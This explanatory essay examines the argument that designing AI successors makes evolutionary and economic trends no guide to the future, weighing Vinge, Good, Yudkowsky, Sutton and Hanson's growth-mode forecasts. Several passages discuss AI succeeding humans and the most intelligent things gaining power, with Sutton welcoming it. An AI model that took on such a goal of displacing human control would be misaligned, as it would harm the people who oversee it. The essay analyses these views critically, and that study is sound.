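# The argument that designed intelligence makes the past no guide to the future

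## What the argument claims and what would count as a break with the past

According to the tipping-point argument about artificial intelligence (AI), once a species designs its own successor, earlier trends in the history of intelligence are no longer a guide to what comes next. A successor here is a kind of agent that replaces humans as the main force shaping the future. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nerve cells to human brains, and someone who extrapolated from that record would expect the next large step to take millions more years. People who accept the argument think this extrapolation is worthless because engineers, not natural selection, will take the next step.

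The argument has no standard statement. Mathematicians, computer scientists, executives and essayists have argued parts of it, often in passing, so any tidy version is a reconstruction.

### The argument in five steps

1. Intelligence on Earth has grown by natural selection and, later, by culture.
2. Humans are the first species to design a successor deliberately.
3. Design works differently from natural selection and culture, and faster.
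4. A past trend tells a forecaster something about the future only while the process behind it lasts.
5. So the trends of evolution are no guide to what machine intelligence will do.

Few people dispute the opening premise. Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts the few million years that natural selection needed to turn ape-like ancestors into early hominids with the roughly ten thousand that technology needed to get from agriculture to space shuttles. But the contrast also counts against the argument, because if culture was already that much faster than selection, the old trend broke long before anyone built a computer.

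Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes the claim about deliberate design almost word for word in his blog post *The Merge*: "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." Edoardo Campanella (2024) draws the same contrast in an essay that the Taipei Times (2024) also carried, writing that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by chance, whereas humans may deliberately produce the machine that outsmarts them. However, The Nation (2026), which dates the blog post to 2017, quotes Altman as now wanting to build tools and "not entities to replace" people. If companies end up building only tools, the argument does not apply, because it is about successors.

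The usual source for the speed of design is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. He wrote that animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran these experiments at much higher speed would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a different reason in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people will understand the intelligence they design and can therefore change it in new ways and at new speeds. This reason is weaker than Vinge's. Altman's post, for example, describes algorithms that no single person understands any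 longer, and engineers produce today's AI systems largely by training them on data rather than by following a detailed design.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about trends and processes. The premise is sensible, since a child who grows six centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten will not be three metres tall at forty, because growing stops. But it leaves open what counts as "the process", and the argument depends a good deal on the answer. The people who announce the break also continue to use the past. Vinge calls the coming change "a throwing away of all the previous rules", and then, asked what happens next, offers the rise of humankind as his analogy. Anyone who reasons that humans outran natural selection and that machines will therefore outrun humans is treating history as a guide. They reject only one way of reading history, the straight extrapolation of a slow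 trend.

### The record so far

The trend includes milestones like these. The dates are the usual round figures, and the oldest could be wrong by tens of millions of years.

| Milestone | Rough date | Time since the milestone before |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | 600 million years ago | |
| First ants | 140 million years ago | 460 million years |
| Human and chimpanzee lines split | 7 million years ago | 130 million years |
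| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | nearly 7 million years |
| Writing | a little over 5,000 years ago | 295,000 years |
| Electronic computers | 1940s | about 5,000 years |

The gaps between milestones shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a few thousand, but this is weak evidence of an accelerating trend, because people tend to pick more milestones close to their own time. Ants are not on the line that leads to humans; the table includes them because writers on AI keep comparing people with ants. More importantly, the table gives only dates, and nobody has measured how much intelligence each milestone added. Gloor himself speaks only of a "weak trend" towards smarter lineages, and adds that evolution never selected for intelligence as such, only for behaviour that was useful in a particular niche. So "the slow trend of evolution" is less well defined than either side tends to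 assume.

### Two things called intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, mentions in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that the researcher Shane Legg collected 71 definitions of intelligence. This dispute mainly involves two senses of the word. The first is cognitive ability, which is what happens inside a head or a computer: remembering, calculating, reasoning and learning. The second is the ability to achieve goals, which includes everything an agent can bring about in the world with whatever tools, energy and allies it has. Gloor explicitly adopts the second, broader sense, reasoning that the agents best able to achieve their goals are the most likely to shape the future.

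Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a point-by-point reply to Gloor, has a thought experiment that pulls the two apart. Suppose everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would yield no more energy. People might improve their machines more quickly after that, but not without limit: Vinding puts the efficiency of most engines and energy technology at 15 to 40 per cent of the physical maximum, which leaves room for a couple of doublings at best. (People could also build more machines, as he grants, though that takes energy and materials as well as brains.)

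The five steps look tighter than they are because the argument slides between two senses of "intelligence", cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals. The evidence that design is fast looks good for cognitive ability. Gloor's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and reached superhuman play in under a day. Vinding replies that the day came after decades of work on hardware and algorithms, and that AlphaZero drew 72 of its 100 games against the rival program Stockfish. Even if design is that fast, it follows only that the slow growth of brains is a poor predictor of how fast machines will get better at thinking. A successor has to shape the future, which takes the ability to achieve goals. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a great gain in cognitive ability brings a comparably great gain in the ability to achieve goals,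 and using one word for both makes it easy to miss that this premise is absent.

The claim may well be true. Humans came to dominate other animals, surely partly because of their brains. Vinding's main evidence against the claim is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed flat or dipped. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of that computing power went into narrow tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the difference between narrow and general ability. He points out that bats already beat people at reading sonar and calculators beat them at arithmetic, but says the deeper questions arise only with machines general enough to stand in for humans at all kinds of tasks.

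Sceptics can also shift between definitions of intelligence. Vinding argues that human civilisation together with its machines is already superintelligent, since it does things no single expert could. This is correct if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals. But it also makes the original worry very hard to state, because every new machine counts as part of the collective it might one day displace.

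### Jumps, changes of pace and changes of mechanism

"Discontinuity" is the general word for a break with a past trend, and people use it to mean at least three different things. Suppose a quantity stands at 50 and rises by 1 unit a year.

Suppose a quantity that normally grows by 1 unit a year gains 50 units in a single day, then goes back to 1 a year. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, collects historical jumps of this sort and measures each by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. The jump in this example is worth about 50 years. The project classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. Nuclear weapons were worth roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. They show no clear advance in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence there is thin. Whether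 the atom bomb was a discontinuity therefore depends on which measure is used.

In a change of pace, the quantity's growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 20 per cent and stays there, so its doubling time falls from 35 years to just under 4. In the first year it gains 10 units instead of the 1 expected from the old trend, which puts it nine years ahead of schedule, just short of AI Impacts' threshold for a jump. No single day stands out, but the same change looks sudden when measurements are further apart. The production of books in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 shortly after the printing press arrived (AI Impacts dates the press to 1492, some forty years too late). With data points fifty years apart, this change of pace alone would count as a jump of about 70 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves such cases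 to judgement. After two surprising points in a row, the researchers generally start a new, faster trend at the third.

In a change of mechanism, the quantity keeps rising by 1 unit a year, but the rise has a different cause. For example, telephone and data cables under the Atlantic were copper before 1980 and optical fibre afterwards. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in total transatlantic bandwidth between 1956 and 2018.

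The cables are a real difficulty for the tipping-point argument. A forecaster in 1979 who rejected the old curve because the new cables carried light in glass instead of current in copper would have discarded a serviceable forecast. The physics had changed, but presumably the process that mattered was engineers and investors chasing demand, and that continued as before. Deliberate design is also a change of mechanism, but the claim that it brings a change of pace, or a jump, needs separate evidence. Writers who agree on the mechanism disagree about this. Vinge expects a runaway, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", while Altman's post describes a gradual merging of people and machines that has already begun.

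These calculations require a measure of intelligence that applies across species, and there isn't one. Gloor offers a scale with rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, average humans at 500 and Einstein at 750, but says he made up the figures to illustrate a point. Kevin Kelly (2017), writing in *Wired*, rejects such scales altogether and thinks the assumptions behind a superhuman takeover lack evidence. Even if Kelly is wrong, a claimed "jump in intelligence" has no definite size until someone specifies how to measure it.

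### Ants, gorillas and chimpanzees

Writers often use comparisons with animals when measurements are lacking. These comparisons serve three separate purposes, and writers often use a single animal for more than one of them.

Some of these comparisons are about power, with the stronger mind dominating the weaker. Campanella's essay opens with what AI researchers call the gorilla problem, in which bigger brains gave humans control of the world and left gorillas on the margin. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) reports a TED talk in which the author Sam Harris suggests that people might come to matter about as much to a machine's grand projects as ants do on a building site. The blog responds with "better at what?", which is a fair question because a comparison about power needs the ability to achieve goals, and Harris talks only of intelligence.

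Other claims are about understanding. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) describes and then disputes the idea that a machine's actions would be as opaque to humans as science and politics are to chimpanzees. He objects that the gap between chimpanzees and humans was a step from zero to one, which nothing can repeat. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer goes further with the idea in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, arguing that humans would struggle to give a superintelligent machine sensible orders even if it were willing to follow them. A machine can be opaque to humans without dominating them, as a chess engine is when it plays moves that grandmasters cannot explain.

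The remaining use is about foresight, and it bears most directly on whether trends are a guide. In Yudkowsky's parable *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two observers who have never met an intelligence argue about the first humans. The Skeptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without building anything complex, and that selection needs millions of years per design. The Believer thinks brains could be a thousand times faster, and his most reckless guess is that in a billion years they might design a thousand-part machine in a decade. Even that guess falls far short of what humans have done. The story is effective, but a reply beneath the post concedes that the analogy is a surface one and would have ended the debate if it proved anything. Another commenter observes that the story shows that radical change is possible but leaves open whether it is probable.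 The Believer also cites a precedent, the first molecule that copied itself, which seems inconsistent with the claim that the past is no guide.

### The three positions

The tipping-point view, which Vinge states most boldly, is that designing a successor replaces the process that produced past trends, so forecasts based on those trends no longer apply. The precedent view is that growth has sped up sharply before, in moving from one long growth mode to the next, and may do so again. Vinding links this idea to the economist Robin Hanson in *When Machines Improve Machines*, but doubts it. Vinding instead takes the continuity view, arguing in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017) that people have always used their best tools to make better ones, and that AI continues that many-sided process rather than replacing it.

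## The case that designing a successor ends the old trends

The tipping-point argument is older than the electronic computer and developed piecemeal over about 160 years. None of the five writers below sets out all of its steps, and the earliest, Samuel Butler, arguably belongs with its opponents.

### From Butler to Sutton

Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, was living in New Zealand when he published *Darwin among the Machines* as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) dates the letter to 13 June 1863 and describes it as the second of several he published there on Darwin's theory. Butler compared the simple lever with the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* and concluded that machines had advanced far faster than animals and plants. He then asked what kind of creature would follow humans as the dominant one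 on Earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors." He wrote that people were giving machines more self-regulating power every day, and that this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humans.

Butler's 1863 letter is half a joke (he regrets that courtship between steam engines seems so remote), but its point about reproduction is careful. Machines already helped to make other machines, yet they still depended on people to reproduce. Butler thought this might change, because people had an interest in changing it.

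However, Butler still treated the past as a guide. He saw machines as the next stage in a series in which plants had developed from minerals and animals had followed plants. He also thought that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for living things.

In a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good said that a good enough machine could be "put to work designing an even better machine." He gave the famous version of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion,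 in which machine ability grows very fast as each machine improves on the last.

The argument relies heavily on Good's definition. If people build a machine that is better than any of them at designing machines, it can presumably design something they could not, including something better than itself. But it doesn't follow that the next improvement will be as large as the last one, or come as soon. Yudkowsky wrote a long paper on this question decades later, and in its final chapter he still called the subject "an open problem".

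Vinge quoted Good at length and combined Good's loop with his own comparison of human thought to natural selection. He saw no reason why progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. He was less consistent about speed. His comparison with natural selection rests on running the same kind of mental simulation much faster, but later in the essay he calls a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, then speed alone does not produce a gap like the one between humans and other animals, and the machines would also have to think better.

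Vinge also dated the event by extrapolating from decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. Largely on that basis, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This is consistent with his argument that the old rules would end, because on his view human engineers would continue the hardware trend until something cleverer took over.

In posts from 2008, Yudkowsky gave the fullest explanation of why the old curves should stop working. He calls natural selection and human thought *optimisation processes* because they find rare, good designs among a vast number of useless ones. Shaking the parts of a car together at random, by contrast, will almost never produce a car. He distinguishes the process that searches from the things it finds. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than it is, but cats do not change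 how it works. What a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass on what they learn, so their inventions arrive much faster than new organs do, but the human brain is much the same as it was when farming began.

On this account, the searchers in the history of life hardly ever changed, while their results kept getting better. Occasionally a result improved the search itself and began a period of faster progress. Yudkowsky's examples are sexual reproduction, which mixes the genes of two parents, and science. A machine that could rewrite its own design would improve the search continually, and no part of the searcher would stay fixed. Yudkowsky therefore thinks a graph of results against time is worth extending only while the searcher remains the same.

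Yudkowsky's account is the best available defence of the premise that a trend is a guide only while the process behind it lasts, because it specifies that process. It also fits the Atlantic cables, where engineers did the searching throughout. Still, Yudkowsky admitted that he was reasoning by analogy, and that such analogies support qualitative predictions at best. His account gives no rate of growth. It also allows for a machine too weak to improve itself, in which case nothing much happens.

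Sutton argues that the universe is passing from replication to design. He told Patel that humans, animals and plants are replicators, whereas AI systems are designed and can themselves design, so a future in which AIs design other AIs might contain no replication. He ranks this transition with the formation of stars, planets and life.

He also argued that succession to AI, or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so there is no consensus on how to run the world. He expected researchers to eventually figure out how intelligence works and to continue past the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

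The claim about resources and power is the premise missing from the five steps, which links cognitive ability to the ability to achieve goals. Sutton states it openly, which is an improvement, but he gives no evidence for it. It isn't true by his own definition of intelligence either, because he follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in treating intelligence as only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. His four points also include no dates and would all hold if the succession took a thousand years, so they support a change of mechanism but don't establish its pace.

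The contrast between replication and design is also less clear than it sounds. Software copies itself far more easily than animals breed, and Sutton himself imagines an AI that sends out a copy to study Indonesia and then has to decide whether it is safe to absorb what the copy has learned. If such copies differ and compete for computers, and the more successful ones multiply, selection is at work again, even though design would change where new variants come from.

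### Why natural selection is slow

All of these writers assume that natural selection is slow. Biologists can calculate roughly how slow it is, at least for a single gene.

Suppose a mutation gives its carriers, on average, 1.03 times as many children as everyone else. Its advantage, which biologists write as *s*, is then 0.03. Suppose also that one individual in a population of *N* = 100,000 carries it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about 1 to *N*. The mutation has all but taken over when one non-carrier remains, which is a ratio of about *N* to 1. So the ratio has to grow by a factor of *N*², and each generation multiplies it by 1 + *s*. For small advantages this gives

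generations to spread ≈ ln(*N*²) / *s* = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so the answer is 23 divided by 0.03, or about 768 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is some 19,000 years for one helpful mutation, nearly four times as long as people have been writing.

Yudkowsky works through this example in his 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Population size makes little difference. With 500,000 individuals instead of 100,000, the time rises only to 875 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage takes 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years.

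Most helpful mutations never spread, because the first few carriers may die childless by bad luck. A mutation's chance of spreading is roughly twice its reproductive advantage, so a 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a mutation, gives a chance of only 6 per cent. Yudkowsky estimates that in a population of a million the same mutation might reappear only once in a hundred generations. It would need about 17 attempts on average, or some 1,700 generations, which is longer than the spread itself would take.

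Organs with many parts are slower still, because natural selection has no foresight and each step has to pay at once. Suppose mutation B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals who also carry mutation A. While 1 per cent of the population has A, B is worth just 0.05 per cent on average and has one chance in a thousand of spreading. B cannot spread now on the strength of being useful later, so in practice it has to wait for A. If each step takes a thousand generations, a chain of a hundred dependent steps takes two and a half million years in a species like ours. (This is somewhat too strict. A reaches half the population in half the time, and by then B is already worth 2.5 per cent.)

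One qualification is that many genes can spread at the same time. Mutations that are already spreading keep their gains while others get started, and only changes that depend on one another have to happen in sequence. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) addresses a calculation that ignores this and requires every gene to come out right in a single trial, which would take a number of years with more than 34,000 zeroes. The 19,000-year figure is the delay for one change, so it is a poor guide to how many changes a species can make in that time.

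The other is that some advantages are very large. A review essay in Inference describes a hypothetical population that digests its only food badly, and a mutant that digests it well and leaves twice as many offspring as its neighbours. If the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles every generation, the mutation takes over a population of 100,000 in about 33 generations, or some 800 years for humans. Short generations help even more, and evolution looks slow in large part because animals live so long. A bacterium that divides every twenty minutes goes through 768 generations in eleven days.

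Selection also took so long to produce intelligence in particular because intelligence was never its target, as Gloor notes, and because large brains have drawbacks. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* mentions that brains use a lot of energy and that babies with larger heads would probably have killed too many mothers in childbirth. Gloor adds that selection can only modify what already exists, one small step at a time, so it tends to get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists. He concludes that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had found the most efficient way to build an intelligent system.

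Natural selection does seem to have acted mostly on traits other than intelligence, and this matters more to the tipping-point argument than the arithmetic does. If selection had favored intelligence above all else for 600 million years, its slow progress would suggest that intelligence is very hard to improve. But nobody knows how fast intelligence would have improved under those conditions, so the slow progress is only weak evidence about whether improving it is hard or easy.

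### What a designer can do instead

Yudkowsky contrasts evolution with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon. The programmer can make a part that is useless today because another part will need it tomorrow. She can change several parts together, learn from a single test, and decide which improvements are worth trying. She can then post the result on the internet for others to copy, whereas foxes and lions can't copy a new snake venom.

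The comparison is slightly too generous to the programmer. Her afternoon's work depends on programming languages, hardware and training that took other people decades to develop, and Yudkowsky concedes that humans still can't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. But even with those decades included, the programmer is still much faster.

A bigger difficulty is that AI engineers don't work much like this programmer. In training, a computer makes a long series of small adjustments to a system, each chosen because it reduces the system's errors a little. Natural selection was slow because it also relied on small steps that had to help immediately. Training is still much faster, because each step takes seconds or less instead of a generation, and because engineers choose what counts as an error, so they can aim at intelligence directly. They can also throw away a whole architecture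 (the system's overall plan) and start again with another, which selection can never do with an animal, since every intermediate animal has to survive. So the argument from speed still holds, but it depends less on foresight than Yudkowsky's programmer suggests.

Gloor takes from Bostrom a list of advantages that a machine could have over a brain:

- **Material.** Signals travel millions of times faster in computer hardware than in brains.
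- **Size.** A skull has to fit through a birth canal, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.
- **Copying and editing.** Engineers can duplicate a program, try variations on it and keep the best.
- **Special modules.** Humans have dedicated brain structures for recognising faces; a machine could have one for programming.
- **Fewer biases.** Designers could leave out overconfidence and similar human failings.
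- **Architecture.** A fresh start could produce something much better than evolution's patchwork.

The advantages of material, size and copying are facts about computers, while the others are predictions of varying quality. Machines that learn from human writing may well pick up human biases along with the knowledge. The claim about architecture, which Gloor thinks could be enormously significant, is the hardest to check before someone builds such a machine. A list of advantages also doesn't show how much each one matters. Signals travel much faster in a pocket calculator than in a mathematician's brain, but the calculator can't do most of what the mathematician does.

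Gloor compares intelligence to speed. The peregrine falcon reaches about 240 miles an hour, and the fastest rockets he mentions reach 36,373, or roughly 150 times that speed. A designer who wants only speed can far outdo the falcon, because natural selection did not breed falcons purely for speed. It did not breed humans purely for intelligence either. Gloor grants that intelligence is harder to reproduce, but sees no reason to think it differs from speed in having a physical limit near the human level.

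This is a convincing argument that humans are not the peak of what is possible, but a weaker one about timing. Speed is one number, and engineers knew how to measure it long before they could build a rocket. A rocket also beats a falcon only at speed, and can't feed or repair itself. If machine intelligence is similarly lopsided, machines could pass humans on many measures and still be far from a successor.

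### Two claims that come apart

Rockets also show that the argument needs two separate claims: that design is faster than natural selection, and that the designed thing becomes the designer. They support only the first, because they outran every animal decades ago but people still design all of them.

If design is faster than evolution but humans go on doing it, then evolution's timetable is useless for forecasting machines, and the tipping-point argument as usually stated is correct. But this result is modest, because a forecaster can use the record of engineering instead of the fossil record, as Vinge did with his hardware curve. The mechanism has changed, and the pace is much faster than biology's, but the new trend may still be steady.

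Suppose that machines take over the designing, but each needs thirty years to produce the next, which is slightly better. Humans would eventually have a successor in the full sense, and Butler's worry about reproduction would be settled. But the change would come at about the pace of human generations, and people would have plenty of time to measure it.

The two claims must be combined to cast doubt on the record of engineering, as well as the record of evolution, as a guide to the future. If the designers are machines and each one designs faster or better than the last, the process behind the engineering trend keeps changing, so by the argument's own premise that trend stops being a guide too. Good and Yudkowsky clearly have this case in mind. Even then, someone has to show that the improvements don't get smaller faster than they become more frequent.

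Writers often treat the claims as one because the evidence for fast design is so strong. The spread-time calculation, the programmer's afternoon and the falcon are all evidence that design outperforms selection, but they don't show whether a machine can do the designing, or how well. Gloor, who does address this, thinks that software would be easier to improve than a brain, because programmers can edit it, and that a machine with human-level intelligence could work on the next version of itself. That expectation is reasonable, but it concerns machines of a certain ability, and we can't infer from the slowness of evolution when such machines will exist.

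### Welcoming it and fearing it

People who accept the argument disagree about whether to welcome designed intelligence. Sutton told Patel that humanity should be proud of giving rise to it, and that people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. Yudkowsky fears its arrival. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he treats whether a machine mind would be helpful or hostile as an open question and sets out to describe a design that would make it benevolent.

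Even individually, the older writers were ambivalent. Good opened his 1966 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but in 1959 he had written that the result might be utopia or extermination. Vinge listed human extinction among the possibilities and admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. Butler predicted that machines would treat people as kindly as people treat their horses and dogs, but then called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

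The forecast does not depend on whether one likes it. Patel, for example, told Sutton that he accepted all four points but still wanted to steer the outcome. He said that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that he would want to know which kind this would be.

The separation isn't perfect, though, because people who fear an outcome may prevent it. Sutton's point about the lack of a world government is meant to rule this out, and Vinge argued that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Both may be right about AI, where the rewards are very large. But competition makes restraint difficult rather than impossible, and "inevitable" is a strong word for a conclusion that depends on what governments decide.

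## The case that the change has precedents

The precedent view rests mainly on farming and industry, each of which made the human economy grow many times faster than before. If machine intelligence causes another speed-up, the earlier ones may give a rough idea of its size.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) gives the most detailed version of this argument.

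### Three growth modes

To measure the world economy over the past two million years, Hanson started from a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had estimated world output from estimates of world population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so total output was roughly population times a small, fixed income. Hanson kept DeLong's figures from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier times he substituted two newer population estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points.

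He then assumed that history consists of a few growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, grows faster than the rest, and eventually dominates. To combine an old sector *x* with a new sector *y*, he used the formula

total = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

The power *a* controls how sudden the changeover is. If *a* is 1, the total is the sum of the two sectors. If *a* is large, the total switches almost at once to whichever sector is bigger, and if *a* is close to zero, the switch is very slow. Hanson searched for the growth rates, starting levels and powers that best fit the data, and got an average error of 1.7 per cent.

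| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 224,000 years | |
| Farmers | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

Farming replaced foraging fairly sharply (*a* = 2.4), which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry arrived much more gradually (*a* = 0.094). Hanson suggests this is because industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. He thinks the simplest explanation for why the economy didn't grow faster earlier is that a new mode of growth only becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

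If a third speed-up were as large as one of the first two, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. This range comes from dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by 246 and by 144. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow more than seven-million-fold in a year.

Hanson admits it is hard to see how an economy could do this, and he expects growth on this scale would hit physical limits within a few decades. He replies to skeptics that similar forecasts would have sounded just as fantastic before the earlier transitions. This is true, but most forecasts that sound fantastic are wrong, so his reply shows only that disbelief doesn't refute the forecast.

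His method is much less informative about when the next mode would begin. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting doublings of the dominant sector instead gives 2067 or 2075.

### How much weight the forecast can bear

Two transitions are very few cases. Hanson adds a third by going back to animals, whose largest brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. The forager economy doubled about 150 times faster, which fits the pattern well. But he grants that brain size and economic output aren't directly comparable.

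The early data are also poor, as Hanson says in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*. Even the standard population figures for more recent millennia, on which DeLong drew, are partly guesswork. The historians who compiled them, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Errors in the oldest population estimates matter less than one might expect, though. If a hundred thousand people were alive two million years ago instead of ten thousand, the average forager doubling time would rise from about 230,000 years to about 375,000, and the lower end of the forecast would fall from 9 days to 6. A more serious worry is that the forager population may not have grown steadily. The early estimates come from researchers who said only that they could not reject exponential growth, and an average over two million years would hide any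 spurts and crashes.

The choice of modes matters far more. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with nearly the same average error (1.8 per cent). This version splits the move from farming to industry into two steps, and the doubling time falls from 860 years to 58 and then to 15. He prefers the version with three modes because the middle step is hard to interpret and seems to be there only to smooth the curve. This is a reasonable preference, but the forecast depends heavily on it:

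| Version | Present doubling time | Past speed-ups | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three modes, gradual changeover | 6.3 years | 246 and 144 | 9 to 16 days |
| Four modes, simple sum | 15 years | 267, 15 and 4 | 3 weeks to 4 years |
| Three modes, with growth as observed | 15 years | 250 and 60 | 3 weeks to 3 months |

The last row uses figures from Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that the economy would double in "a week to a month", which does not follow from a doubling time of 15 years and fits 6.3 years better. When he first announced the idea, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he gave a range of one month to four years.

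The 6.3-year doubling time is the rate that the fitted curve approaches once industry has fully taken over, and nobody has observed it. On that curve, the new sector only overtakes the old one in 2020. When the two are equal, Hanson's formula gives the whole economy the average of their growth rates, so the world economy should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years by 2020. According to the economic researcher David Roodman, it actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Roodman uses a different data series, so the comparison is rough, but growth seems to have been clearly slower than the curve implies. If the industrial mode has already reached its full speed, the 9-to-16-day forecast starts from a doubling time that is too short.

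Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data from before 1900 and seeing what growth they implied for the next century. Output actually grew 37-fold. The four-mode sum implied 35-fold growth, while the three-mode version he prefers implied only 22-fold. It had put the changeover to industry about forty years too late. He concluded that his estimates of growth rates are more reliable than his estimates of timing. But the test also favours the four-mode version, whose forecast is much vaguer.

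He has also looked for evidence in archaeology. In *Testing My Growth Model* he explains that his model requires a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, whereas many archaeologists had believed in a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. He cites findings that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than people had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later sites. These findings count against a sudden revolution, but they fit any theory of gradual change, including the view that there were no separate modes. A commenter on the post also complained that a change "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most people who heard it would be dead before anyone could check.

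Another objection is that Hanson's list of transitions looks arbitrary, because it includes farming but leaves out fire, writing and computers. Hanson answers in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that most big changes happen within a growth mode and do not raise the growth rate. This is a good answer because it gives a test that anyone can apply to a proposed milestone, though it doesn't settle whether industry was one transition or two.

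Hanson defends the method modestly, saying that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns there are. He is just as cautious in the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper, where he writes that the evidence "weakly suggests" a new growth mode with a doubling time in days. That caution seems about right for the claim that another great speed-up is possible, but a range as narrow as 9 to 16 days implies more precision than the data can support.

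### One accelerating curve

The main alternative has no separate modes. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted world output since 10,000 BC with a single curve in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger.

He explains why this might happen with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose that over a generation people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, as if there were two economies. Better technology doubles it again, because everyone can use a new idea at once, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input gains four units instead of one, going from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology stayed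 the same, growth would not speed up.

The curve for growth like this reaches infinity on a definite date. If each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into three times the length of the first. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and arrived, apparently as a joke, at Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

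Roodman added random shocks to his curve, so that a plague or a lucky invention could set history back or move it forward. In one of his simulated histories the economy takes off by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. When he started the simulations from the real economy of 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

He doesn't believe output will become infinite. Inventions take time to spread, and he thinks an infinity is a sign that the model omits something that becomes important later. When he added natural resources to one version, the economy took off, used them up and collapsed. He takes this as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might grow explosively or shrink. He considers AI the most plausible cause of explosive growth.

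Hanson also tried a simple accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, much higher than that of his curve with three growth modes. But the three-mode curve was bound to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple accelerating curve has only two or three.

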